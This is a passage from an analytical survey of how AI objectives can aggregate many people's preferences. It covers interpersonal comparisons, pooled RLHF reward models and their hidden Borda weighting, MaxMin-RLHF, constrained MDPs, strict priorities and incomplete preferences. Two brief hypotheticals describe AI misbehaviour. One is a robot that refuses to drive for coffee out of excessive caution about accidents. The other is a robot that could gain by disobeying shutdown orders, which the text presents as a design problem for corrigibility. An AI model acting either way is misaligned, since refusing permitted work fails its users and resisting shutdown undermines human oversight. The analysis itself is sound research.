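Money is another possible scale, since we could compare how much each person would pay for an option. Pivato objects that this favours the rich, because an extra dollar usually adds less to their utility than to a poor person's. A rich resident might offer $1,000 to move a bus stop that a poor resident would pay $50 to keep, even if the poor resident needs the stop more.

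A designer could also give up on utility and compare resources, as Rawls does with primary goods. But the designer then has to combine health, wealth, freedom and much else into one index. Arrow's example of a patient with haemophilia shows how hard it is to weigh health against income (section 3). Pivato adds that it is unclear why one index should apply to two people with very different preferences and goals. For example, a concert pianist and a long-distance runner would disagree about how bad it is to lose a finger.

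Pivato proposes making only the comparisons we are confident about. If Zara and her family are healthy and safe while Juan and his family are suffering in a concentration camp, Zara is better off. If their circumstances are similar, we may be unable to tell who is better off. Pivato also points out that people already compare different psychological states in their own lives. Someone can judge that they were happier at university than at school, or choose a therapy that will change what they want.

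His model ranks pairs, each made up of a type of person and that person's circumstances. The ranking must agree with each type's own preferences about their circumstances. It must also include some comparisons between types. Whatever circumstances one type is in, there must be some in which another type would be clearly better off than the first, and some in which they would be clearly worse off. Many other pairs can remain unranked.

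We can use such a ranking by accepting a conclusion only if it holds on every scale that fits our comparisons. Suppose we know Tom's original utilities are right to within 2 points, so we may need to add the same number, anywhere from −2 to 2, to all of them.

| Option | Lowest utility if we add −2 | If we add 0 | If we add 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 4 |

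C beats A on every scale, so rough knowledge is enough to rule out giving Ida the whole scholarship. But such knowledge doesn't settle whether C is better than D, which is the main drawback of approximate comparison. Pivato replies that many public questions can be answered with low precision, such as whether to transfer wealth from the extremely rich to the extremely poor.

How to handle the remaining gaps depends on why they exist. If a true scale exists but we don't know it, we could assign probabilities to the possible scales and average over them. If there is no fact about whether Ida or Tom is better off, the group's ranking is incomplete, and no single utility function can represent it.

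### Comparing ranks instead of utilities

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) studies several people who have different reward functions in the same environment. Observing how someone acts could at best reveal their rewards up to a choice of zero and unit, so the paper looks for rules that give the same answer whatever zero and unit we use for each person. It does this by comparing how highly each person ranks a policy.

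Policies can randomise, so there are infinitely many to rank. The method represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, much like the linear program in section 8. The possible policies then form a solid shape, and we can measure how much of its volume is made up of policies a person likes less than a given one.

For example, suppose the foundation can choose among A, B and C with any probabilities. The possible policies then form a triangle. Ida and Tom each prefer the coin toss M to 58% of these policies and the small grants to 40%. Adding 7 to Tom's utilities or doubling them would not change his percentages.

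The *max-quantile* rule selects the policy whose lowest percentage is highest, so it is maximin applied to ranks. Here it selects M. Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that everyone likes at least as much as 1/e (about 37%) of all policies. The shape's centre of mass is one such policy. The policies that a person likes less than the centre lie on one side of a flat cut through it, and the mathematician Branko Grünbaum proved that each side of such a cut has at least 1/e of the volume.

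In an experiment, a program could inspect one of five warehouses at a time, and each of five people cared about a different warehouse. The experimenters put each person's rewards on a different, randomly chosen scale. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when there is perfect equality. The index was 0.02 under the max-quantile rule, 0.29 when the program maximised the lowest return (with ties broken as in leximin), and 0.44 when it maximised the total.

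This comparison favours the max-quantile rule because the experimenters rescaled everyone's returns to run from 0 to 1 before measuring inequality. Rescaling is appropriate if differences in scale mean nothing. But if larger numbers represent larger losses, a fair program should take those differences into account.

Ranks also depend on how we describe the options. Suppose the foundation's software lists the scholarship for Tom twice, under two names. This creates no new outcome, but it increases the share of policies that are good for Tom. Ida now prefers the coin toss to 79% of policies, while Tom prefers it to only 31%. The max-quantile rule would therefore raise Tom's chance of the scholarship from 50% to about 64%.

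*Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) accepts that social choice doesn't require interpersonal comparisons of welfare in a narrow sense, but argues that a broader version of the claim that it requires such comparisons still has support. The max-quantile rule illustrates why one might think so. It doesn't compare utilities, but it treats 58% for Ida as equivalent to 58% for Tom, however much each of them has at stake. When several policies tie, Alamdari and colleagues suggest scaling each person's returns so that their worst policy is at 0 and their best at 1, then choosing the tied policy with the highest sum.

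### What a reward model learns from many people

So far, we have assumed that we know each person's utilities on some scale, but developers of language models usually have only people's choices. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these choices and then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards.

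The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of choosing response x over response y is

1/(1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

If the two rewards are equal, the probability of choosing x is 50%. If r(x) is higher by log 2, or about 0.69, the probability is two thirds. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so choices can't determine a zero point. The unit comes from how consistently people choose, which is a questionable measure of how much they care. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that people would almost always reject a response with an obvious spelling error or one with dangerous medical advice. The model would therefore treat fixing the spelling and removing the dangerous advice as equally important.

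Developers usually pool everyone's choices and fit one reward model. If people compare every pair of responses equally often, the fitted rewards rank the responses by how many comparisons each wins. This ranking matches that of the *Borda count*, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers can adopt this rule without intending to.

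The Borda count can differ greatly from average utility. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example with two responses, x and y. Everyone's utility for y is 0. Utility for x is 1 for 70% of people and a large negative number, say −10, for the other 30%. Those who like x choose it 73% of the time, and the others almost never do. So x wins 51% of comparisons and gets the higher reward. But its average utility is −2.3 and its lowest is −10, so both the sum and maximin favour y.

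Aouad and colleagues explain this as a hidden weighting. Under certain assumptions about the data, pooling weights each person in proportion to the average of p(1 − p), where p is their probability of choosing a given response. People with the firmest preferences therefore have the least influence, since p(1 − p) is about 0.01 for someone who makes the same choice 99% of the time, compared with 0.25 for someone who chooses at random.

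Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe the result differently. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features and that the model faces the same mix of questions in training and in use. Under these assumptions, a model that chooses according to the fitted probabilities has the same expected effect on each person as picking a random labeller for each question and copying that labeller's choice.

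Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider two responses, one supported by just over half of the population and the other by just under half. A model trained to maximise the reward, with no penalty for departing from its original behaviour, always gives the slightly more popular response. A tiny change in opinion could make it always give the other one.

### When no reward fits

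A single reward model can also fail when people's collective preferences form a cycle. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses as follows.

| Group | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | x, y, z |
| 2 | y, z, x |
| 3 | z, x, y |

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example of preferences that no reward function r can fit. In the example, two thirds of people prefer response x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. To match these proportions, r(x) − r(y), r(y) − r(z) and r(z) − r(x) would each have to be log 2, so their sum would be 3 log 2. But the sum is always 0, because each reward is added once and subtracted once. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward and so predicts an even split on every pair.

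Nobody in this example has circular preferences. If each person's utilities for their first, second and third choices are 2, 1 and 0 on a common scale, all three responses have the same total utility, so the group's totals are consistent. Choosing a response at random would give everyone an expected utility of 1 and is the best choice under ex ante maximin. The circle appears only when we treat the proportion of people who prefer a response as a measure of how much better it is.

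Dong and colleagues also show that a more detailed reward model doesn't always fit better. If the model can't distinguish x from z, it must predict an even split between them, although only a third of people prefer x. If it can distinguish all three responses, it must fit preferences that run in a circle. In their experiments on simulated data and three real datasets, one of them about sushi preferences, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

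### A reward for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed learning a separate reward for each group and applying maximin to them. Their "impossibility result" is a lower bound on how much a group loses when developers train on one pooled reward. The loss is the difference, measured by the group's own reward, between the policy that is best for the group and the policy that pooled training produces. It is at least

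c × ε × (1 − η),

where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. The constant c depends on the reward model's features and on the penalty for departing from the original language model. The bound rises as a group becomes smaller or more unusual. But c can be tiny, so the theorem doesn't tell us how large the loss is in practice.

The method works even if developers don't know who belongs to which group. It starts with several reward models, then alternates between assigning each person to the model that best predicts their choices and refitting each model to the people assigned to it. It then trains the language model in small steps, each time using the reward of the group currently doing worst, as in the game with shifting weights (section 8).

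In a small experiment with the language model GPT-2, 80% of the simulated people preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training on a pooled reward produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, and used GPT-4 in place of people. The table shows how often a pooled reward model correctly predicted each group's choices. It also shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's.

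| Training | Correct, majority | Correct, minority | Wins, majority | Wins, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, groups of equal size | 67% | 70% | 56% | 52% |
| Pooled, 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% | 58% | 44% |
| Pooled, 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% | 55% | 48% |
| Pooled, 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% | 55% | 45% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | | | 58% | 60% |

When one group outnumbered the other, the pooled reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. MaxMin-RLHF did better for the minority without hurting the majority, and it had similar results with two other pairs of groups. However, the test had only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of around 7 percentage points, and the small differences in the table could be due to chance.

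MaxMin-RLHF also has the problem from the start of this section. It finds the worst-off group by comparing reward levels across different groups' models, but the data determine only differences between rewards within each model. We could add 5 to every reward in the worse-off group's model without changing how well the model fits that group's choices. If the gap between the two groups were less than 5, training would then ignore that group and optimize for the other. The method therefore assumes comparable levels without giving a way to find them.

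### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Some later methods try to recover average utility, which requires comparable units. The *sign estimator* by Aouad and colleagues fits the reward model using only the direction of the majority's preference on each pair, not its size. They prove that this gives the same ranking as average utility if people's tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, everyone's choices are equally noisy, and some reference option has a utility of 0 for everyone.

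In a test on simulated people modelled on real users, the estimator reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%, even though the simulation didn't assume symmetric tastes. But it doesn't solve the paper's own example with the 70% and the 30%, where tastes are far from symmetric and x still wins 51% of comparisons. A circle like the one above also shows that tastes are not symmetric, because average utilities can't form a circle.

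Whitfill and Slocum measure strength of preference directly. They prove that no method that uses only choices between responses can always find the best model. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, and another makes two stylistic improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins more comparisons, but the first is much better. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five labellers how much they would pay for each improvement and collected over 25,000 answers. A model trained on these answers predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices.

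Whitfill and Slocum want to satisfy a single preference, that of the model's developer, rather than combine the preferences of different people. Anyone who used their data to combine preferences would face Pivato's objection to money. They divide each labeller's answers by how much those answers vary, which removes the advantage of someone who offers ten times as much for everything, but also removes any real difference in how much people care. Because the answers measure improvements, they could be used to add up people's utilities but not to apply maximin, which needs levels of utility.

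Other methods use only how people rank responses. Kim and colleagues want the chance of each response to reflect the proportion of people who like it best. Choosing a random person and giving their favourite response would achieve this exactly, but comparisons between pairs don't always show how many people like each response best. Their method therefore works out which proportions are possible. For example, anyone whose favourite is x prefers x to every other response, so the proportion who like x best can't exceed x's lowest win rate. In the circle, each response's lowest win rate is one third, so exactly a third of people must like each one best.

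Proportional methods can miss good compromises. If half the population likes Ida's scholarship best and the other half likes Tom's best, exact proportionality leads to a coin toss between the two and would never choose the small grants, even if they were worth 9 to each candidate instead of 4.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward with several weighted ones. For every pair of responses, the total weight of the rewards that favour a response should match the proportion of people who prefer it. In the circle, three equally weighted rewards, one for each group's ranking, match these proportions exactly. The rewards need not correspond to real groups, because different populations can produce the same proportions. A developer can use them to offer several answers or let users choose between models, but the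 rewards don't show which group is worst off.

Wojtowicz and colleagues set the zero point of each person's welfare at the level that person would get if the model chose between responses at random. They let a designer maximise a weighted sum of people's welfare while guaranteeing each person a minimum. This guarantee has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. Setting the same minimum for everyone and raising it as far as possible gives maximin.

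The method was applied to the choices of 2,387 people who had compared language model responses. Maximising the sum of utilities left some people worse off than random choice would have, and so did pooled RLHF. The guarantee prevented this but lowered average welfare.

Guaranteeing that nobody does worse than under random choice doesn't require comparing utilities between people, because each person is compared only with their own baseline. Maximising the sum of utilities does require such comparisons, as does finding the highest minimum that everyone can share. Wojtowicz and colleagues base their units on how consistently each person chooses, so their method faces the same objection as the Bradley-Terry model.

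| Method | What it must compare between people |
|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | Levels |
| Highest shared minimum | Levels |
| Sign estimator | Units |
| Willingness to pay, if used for several people | Units |
| No one worse off than under random choice | Nothing |
| Max-quantile rule | Ranks, but not utilities |
| Population-proportional alignment | Nothing |
| Pairwise calibrated rewards | Nothing |

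## Should fairness be kept outside the utility function?

So far, we have tried to write fairness into the number that an agent maximises. A designer could instead impose fairness as a separate requirement, give it strict priority over everything else, or leave some options unranked. Each approach violates at least one of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

### A floor under everyone's expected utility

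Suppose the foundation maximises Ida's and Tom's total expected utility, provided that each of them can expect at least 3. Giving Ida the scholarship (option A) fails to meet this minimum, because Tom gets 0. The small grants (C) meet it with a total of 8. The coin toss (M) gives each candidate an expected 5, so it also meets the minimum and has a higher total of 10. The foundation will therefore toss a coin, which can be biased as long as each candidate has at least a 30% chance.

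Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of problem a *constrained Markov decision process*. The agent maximises its expected return from one reward function while keeping its expected returns from others above fixed thresholds. The linear program from section 8 can solve such problems if the designer fixes the floor instead of raising it as far as possible.

Bowling and colleagues show that this kind of goal can violate independence. In their example, an agent goes left (L) or right (R) twice and has two reward functions, r₁ and r₂. We can think of r₁ as the total benefit and r₂ as how far the worst-off group is above or below its floor. The agent maximises expected r₁ while keeping expected r₂ at 0 or more.

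| History | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

Let X be an even chance of RL or RR, and let Y be LL for certain. We can then mix each evenly with RR.

| Lottery | Expected r₁ | Expected r₂ | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Y | 1 | −1 | No |
| Half X, half RR | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half Y, half RR | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

X is better than Y because Y breaks the constraint. But when each is mixed with RR, both mixtures are allowed, and the one with Y is better because it has a higher expected r₁. This violates independence, under which mixing both lotteries with RR should not change which is better.

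The scholarship rule has the same problem. It ranks the grants (C) above giving Ida the scholarship (A), because giving it to Ida breaks the floor. But the ranking reverses if we mix each option evenly with giving Tom the scholarship (B). A becomes the coin toss, which the rule allows, while C becomes a lottery with expected utilities of 2 for Ida and 7 for Tom, which it forbids.

The rule also violates continuity. A lottery that gives Ida a 70% chance and Tom a 30% chance has expected utilities of 7 and 3, so it is allowed and beats the grants. Under continuity, some mixture of this lottery with A should be exactly as good as the grants. But including even a tiny chance of A puts Tom below 3, which makes the mixture worse than the grants. (Bowling and colleagues' own example for continuity treats RR as breaking the constraint, although its r₂ is 1. The example works if we use LL instead.)

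### Is the goal at fault, or the axioms?

Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained problems do not always fit their definition of a goal. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue instead, in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, that animals do have constrained goals, such as gathering food while keeping the risk of death within a limit, and that a single reward therefore can't represent everything an animal pursues. They explain that preferences reverse because the limit applies to an average, so mixing in a safe option can bring a risky one within the limit.

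Whether this is reasonable depends on what the floor is for. If the foundation awards 100 scholarships a year and cares about each school's share, an award to one school can make up for an earlier award to another. But we could then treat the whole year as one outcome and apply the floor to what each school actually receives. When there is only one scholarship, the loser gets only the chance they had. A foundation that thinks this is enough must value chances in themselves, as Diamond did, and it faces the same question about whether to toss again (section 5).

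Violating continuity is harder to defend. Hamidi and Deacon point out that bodies have lethal limits, so an animal needs to stay within them more than it needs to maximise anything. But a lethal limit applies to actual outcomes, and an ordinary utility function can give death a very low value. Nothing comparable happens to Tom when his expected utility falls from 3 to 2.999.

A constraint on averages can also make an agent's choice depend on situations it isn't in. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives an example in which an agent starts on the left or on the right. On the right it has no choice and receives 1 from both reward functions. On the left it can stay, which earns 0 from both, or move, which earns 1 from the main reward function and −1 from the constrained one. Only the first step counts, and the expected constrained reward must be at least 0.

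| Chance of starting on the left | Best probability of moving |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 100% | 0% |

An agent on the left knows where it is, but how often it should move depends on how likely it was to start on the right. If moving harms someone, the agent may do more harm because it could have started somewhere harmless.

The best policy here is often random, and Szepesvári notes that randomisation is hard to justify in applications such as self-driving cars, where people want decisions they can explain and reproduce. If the foundation refused to use chance, a floor of 3 would leave it with only the small grants. In larger problems, even checking whether a non-random policy can meet the constraints is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in every case unless P = NP.

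### Strict priorities

A designer could instead apply the floor to what people end up with. The floor has strict priority if no gain in the total can justify even a slightly higher risk that someone falls below it. Rawls gives basic liberties this kind of priority over income.

In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner studied utility theory without the continuity axiom. He proved that preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence exactly when we can give each outcome a list of numbers, (u₁, …, u_d), and rank lotteries by their lists of expected values. We compare the first numbers in the lists, and move to each later number only if all the earlier ones are equal. If one number is enough, continuity holds too. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends Hausner's theorem to reinforcement learning.

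For example, let u₁ be −1 if someone loses a basic liberty and 0 otherwise, and let u₂ be the lowest income. One policy has a 1% chance that someone loses a basic liberty and an expected lowest income of £20,000. Another has a 1.1% chance and £40,000. Their lists are (−0.01, 20,000) and (−0.011, 40,000), so the first policy is better, and it would still be better if the second had an expected lowest income of £1 million.

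Shakerinava and colleagues show when two numbers are enough to rank lotteries. Under their *Safety First* axiom, one outcome is so bad that adding any chance of it to a safe lottery makes the result worse than every safe lottery. If the safe lotteries also satisfy continuity among themselves, we can rank all lotteries by the chance of avoiding the disaster, and break ties by expected utility given that it is avoided. When rewards arrive over time, each is multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster afterwards, so a reward of 5 followed by a 20% risk of disaster contributes 4.

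Lists can express some rules that single numbers can't, such as the version of leximin for lotteries in section 6. But lists still satisfy independence, so they can't represent ex ante maximin.

Strict priorities also don't require randomisation. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that some non-random policy is best from every starting state if every number in the list is discounted. Their proof doesn't directly cover the Safety First case, where the probability of disaster isn't discounted.

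The main objection to strict priorities is that a lower priority matters only when the higher ones are exactly tied. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives the example of a robot whose first priority is not to kill anyone. It might refuse to drive out for coffee, because every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. Similarly, if liberties take strict priority over the income of the poorest, that income would almost never affect the choice between two tax policies, because the policies probably differ slightly in how likely they are to cause unrest that threatens someone's liberties.

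We could try to avoid this by ignoring small differences in risk, say those below 1 percentage point.

| Policy | Risk to liberties | Lowest income |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0% | £10,000 |
| Moderate | 0.6% | £20,000 |
| Bold | 1.2% | £30,000 |

The moderate policy now beats the cautious one, and the bold policy beats the moderate one. But the cautious policy beats the bold one, because their risks differ by more than 1 point. This violates transitivity. We could instead allow any policy whose risk is within 1 point of the safest available policy's. That avoids the cycle, but which policy we choose then depends on which others are available. We would choose the moderate policy from all three, but the bold policy if the cautious one were unavailable.

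Strict priority works better when an agent can be sure of meeting the first requirement. Benavoli and colleagues apply it to a robot that must shut down when told to. Suppose the robot gets a bonus for obeying, and each task it could complete by disobeying is worth up to 10. A bonus of 11 outweighs one task but not two, and no finite bonus outweighs every possible number of tasks. With an infinite bonus, every obedient plan would have the same infinite value, so the robot couldn't choose between them. Ranking plans by obedience first and tasks second avoids both problems. Benavoli and colleagues call such preferences *non-Archimedean*, meaning that some differences are too large for any number of smaller ones to outweigh.

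This works because many plans are equally obedient, so the robot can still choose between them by how well they complete the tasks. If the robot estimated the probability that each plan would accidentally prevent a shutdown, most of these ties would disappear.

Rawls's ordering has a similar defence. A constitution either gives everyone an equal vote or doesn't, and the difference principle can choose among the many possible constitutions that do. This defence doesn't work for an agent that compares policies by the probability that someone will lose the vote.

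### The case against strict objective functions

Some theorists would give up completeness instead. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as who gets medical care, should not have a strict objective function. He starts from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, and uses several theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. We can illustrate the simplest theorem with four populations.

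| Population | Members and their welfare |
|---|---|
| P | 1,000 people at 100 |
| Q | 1,000 people at 101 and a huge number at 1 |
| R | As many people as in Q, all at 2 |
| S | As many people as in Q, all at 3 |

Each of the following conditions seems reasonable:

- *Dominance Addition:* making everyone better off and adding people with lives worth living doesn't make things worse. So Q is at least as good as P.
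- *Inequality Aversion:* if enough people are badly off, raising them all slightly is worth lowering a few well-off people to the same level. So R is at least as good as Q.
- *Egalitarian Dominance:* if two populations have the same size and are both perfectly equal, the one with higher welfare is better. So S is better than R.
- *Quality:* some population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population whose members have very low positive welfare, however many there are. If P is such a population, it is at least as good as S.

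Together, these conditions imply that S is better than itself. An objective function gives each population one number, so it must violate at least one condition. Learning the function from human judgements doesn't help, because the judgements of people who accept all four conditions are circular in the same way. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible for a designer to choose which condition to give up while there is so much disagreement about it. He proposes that such systems should instead be uncertain about what is better.

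He also proves how much uncertainty they need. Suppose a system assigns probabilities to different complete rankings, and n conditions form a circle. Every complete ranking violates at least one condition, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one condition must have a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. For the four conditions above, that minimum is 25%.

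If the system leaves some comparisons open instead of assigning probabilities, it must leave open at least two. If it left open only the comparison between P and S, for example, the other three would imply by transitivity that S is better than P.

### Does the argument apply to a fixed population?

The foundation's decision doesn't change how many people exist, so this circle doesn't arise. Eckersley also discusses a theorem about six unwelcome conclusions, only two of which compare populations of the same size. One is that a less equal population with lower average happiness can be better than a perfectly equal one. The other is that a population can be better even though everyone in it is worse off. The utilitarian sum and maximin each avoid both conclusions.

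But chance creates a circle even with a fixed population. In the scholarship example, three judgements conflict:

- The coin toss is better than the grants, because both candidates prefer it.
- The grants are better than giving Ida the scholarship, because nobody ends up with nothing.
- Giving Ida the scholarship is as good as the coin toss, as independence requires when A and B are equally good (section 5).

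Eckersley's theorem therefore applies with n = 3, so an uncertain system must give at least one of these judgements at least a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

His conclusion that we should avoid a strict objective function also depends on his claim that nobody should yet choose which condition to give up, which is a judgement about moral disagreement. In the scholarship case, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve give serious arguments for rejecting the first judgement (section 6), and Diamond does the same for the third. A foundation that considered these arguments and then adopted one ranking would not obviously be irresponsible.

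### Leaving options unranked

The economist Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without completeness in 1962. One way to model incomplete preferences is to use several utility functions and rank one option above another only if all the functions agree. For example, if the foundation accepts both the utilitarian sum and ex post maximin, it would rank one option above another only when both criteria do.

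| Option | Utilitarian sum | Ex post maximin |
|---|---|---|
| A: scholarship for Ida | 10 | 0 |
| C: small grants | 8 | 4 |
| M: coin toss | 10 | 0 |
| Both or neither | 10 | 5 |

"Both or neither" is better than the grants by both standards. The grants are unranked against both the coin toss and A. Two of the three comparisons in the circle are therefore unranked, the minimum that Eckersley's theorem allows.

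Being unranked is different from being equally good. If we raise each grant from 4 to 4.1, the new grants are better than the old ones by both standards but still unranked against the coin toss. If the old grants and the toss had been equally good, this small improvement would have made the grants better than the toss.

Benavoli and colleagues argue that ignoring this difference can mislead a machine that learns from people's choices. Suppose a judge choosing between the toss and the grants gives weight w to the sum and 1 − w to ex post maximin. The toss is worth 10w and the grants 4 + 4w, so she chooses the toss if w is above two thirds. If her weight varies around two thirds from day to day, her choices will vary too, and she will seem unreliable even though her underlying values haven't changed.

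In Benavoli and colleagues' model, a robot can act immediately, do nothing or let the person decide. If the robot is certain what the person wants, it never defers to someone who seems unreliable. But if a rational person can answer that two options are incomparable, deferring is never clearly worse than the robot's other options. Benavoli and colleagues point out that the comparisons used to train language models usually don't allow this answer.

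In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues go further and suggest that preferences are only one way to express goals, and that researchers should consider others, including constraints, logical goals and open-ended goals. A designer can also combine approaches. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* proves a theorem for strict priorities that does not require preferences to be complete.

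### An agent must still choose

A defender of a single utility function can reply that even if the foundation can't rank the toss and the grants, it must still choose one or leave both candidates with nothing. Eckersley suggests that an undecided system could ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or do more research, but he admits none is ideal. On the defender's view, every choice implies a trade-off, so we should state the trade-offs openly and make them consistent.

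This reply is convincing when an agency makes many decisions about the same things. Eckersley mentions that the US Environmental Protection Agency puts a monetary value on reducing the risk of death. Suppose an agency pays $10 million to prevent one death on the roads but refuses to pay $1 million to prevent one in hospitals. It could prevent more deaths by moving money from roads to hospitals, and calling lives and money incomparable would not justify failing to do so.

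The reply also identifies a risk for agents with incomplete preferences. The foundation might exchange grants worth 4.1 for the coin toss, then exchange the toss for grants worth 4. In each exchange it ranks neither option above the other, but it ends up with grants that are worse by both standards than the ones it started with. It can avoid this without a complete ranking by remembering the options it has given up and refusing anything worse than one of them.

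The reply is weaker as an argument that the agent really has a single utility function. The foundation's choosing the toss once doesn't show that it thinks the toss is better, because it may have had to choose something. And although every fixed way of acting maximises some reward function (section 2), that function may rank the other policies in the wrong order. With strict priorities, an agent can always follow a complete ranking even though there is no finite trade-off between its priorities.

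The reply also fails for constraints on averages. In Szepesvári's example, if the agent has a 75% chance of starting on the left, the constraint implies a one-for-one trade-off between the two rewards. If we add the rewards at that rate, moving is worth 1 − 1 = 0, the same as staying, so the best policy ties with unacceptable ones, such as always moving. The fixed weights in section 8 have the same problem. If the chance of starting on the left falls below 50%, the agent can always move without breaking the constraint, and the implied trade-off drops to zero. But an agent still using the one-for-one rate would have no reason to move.
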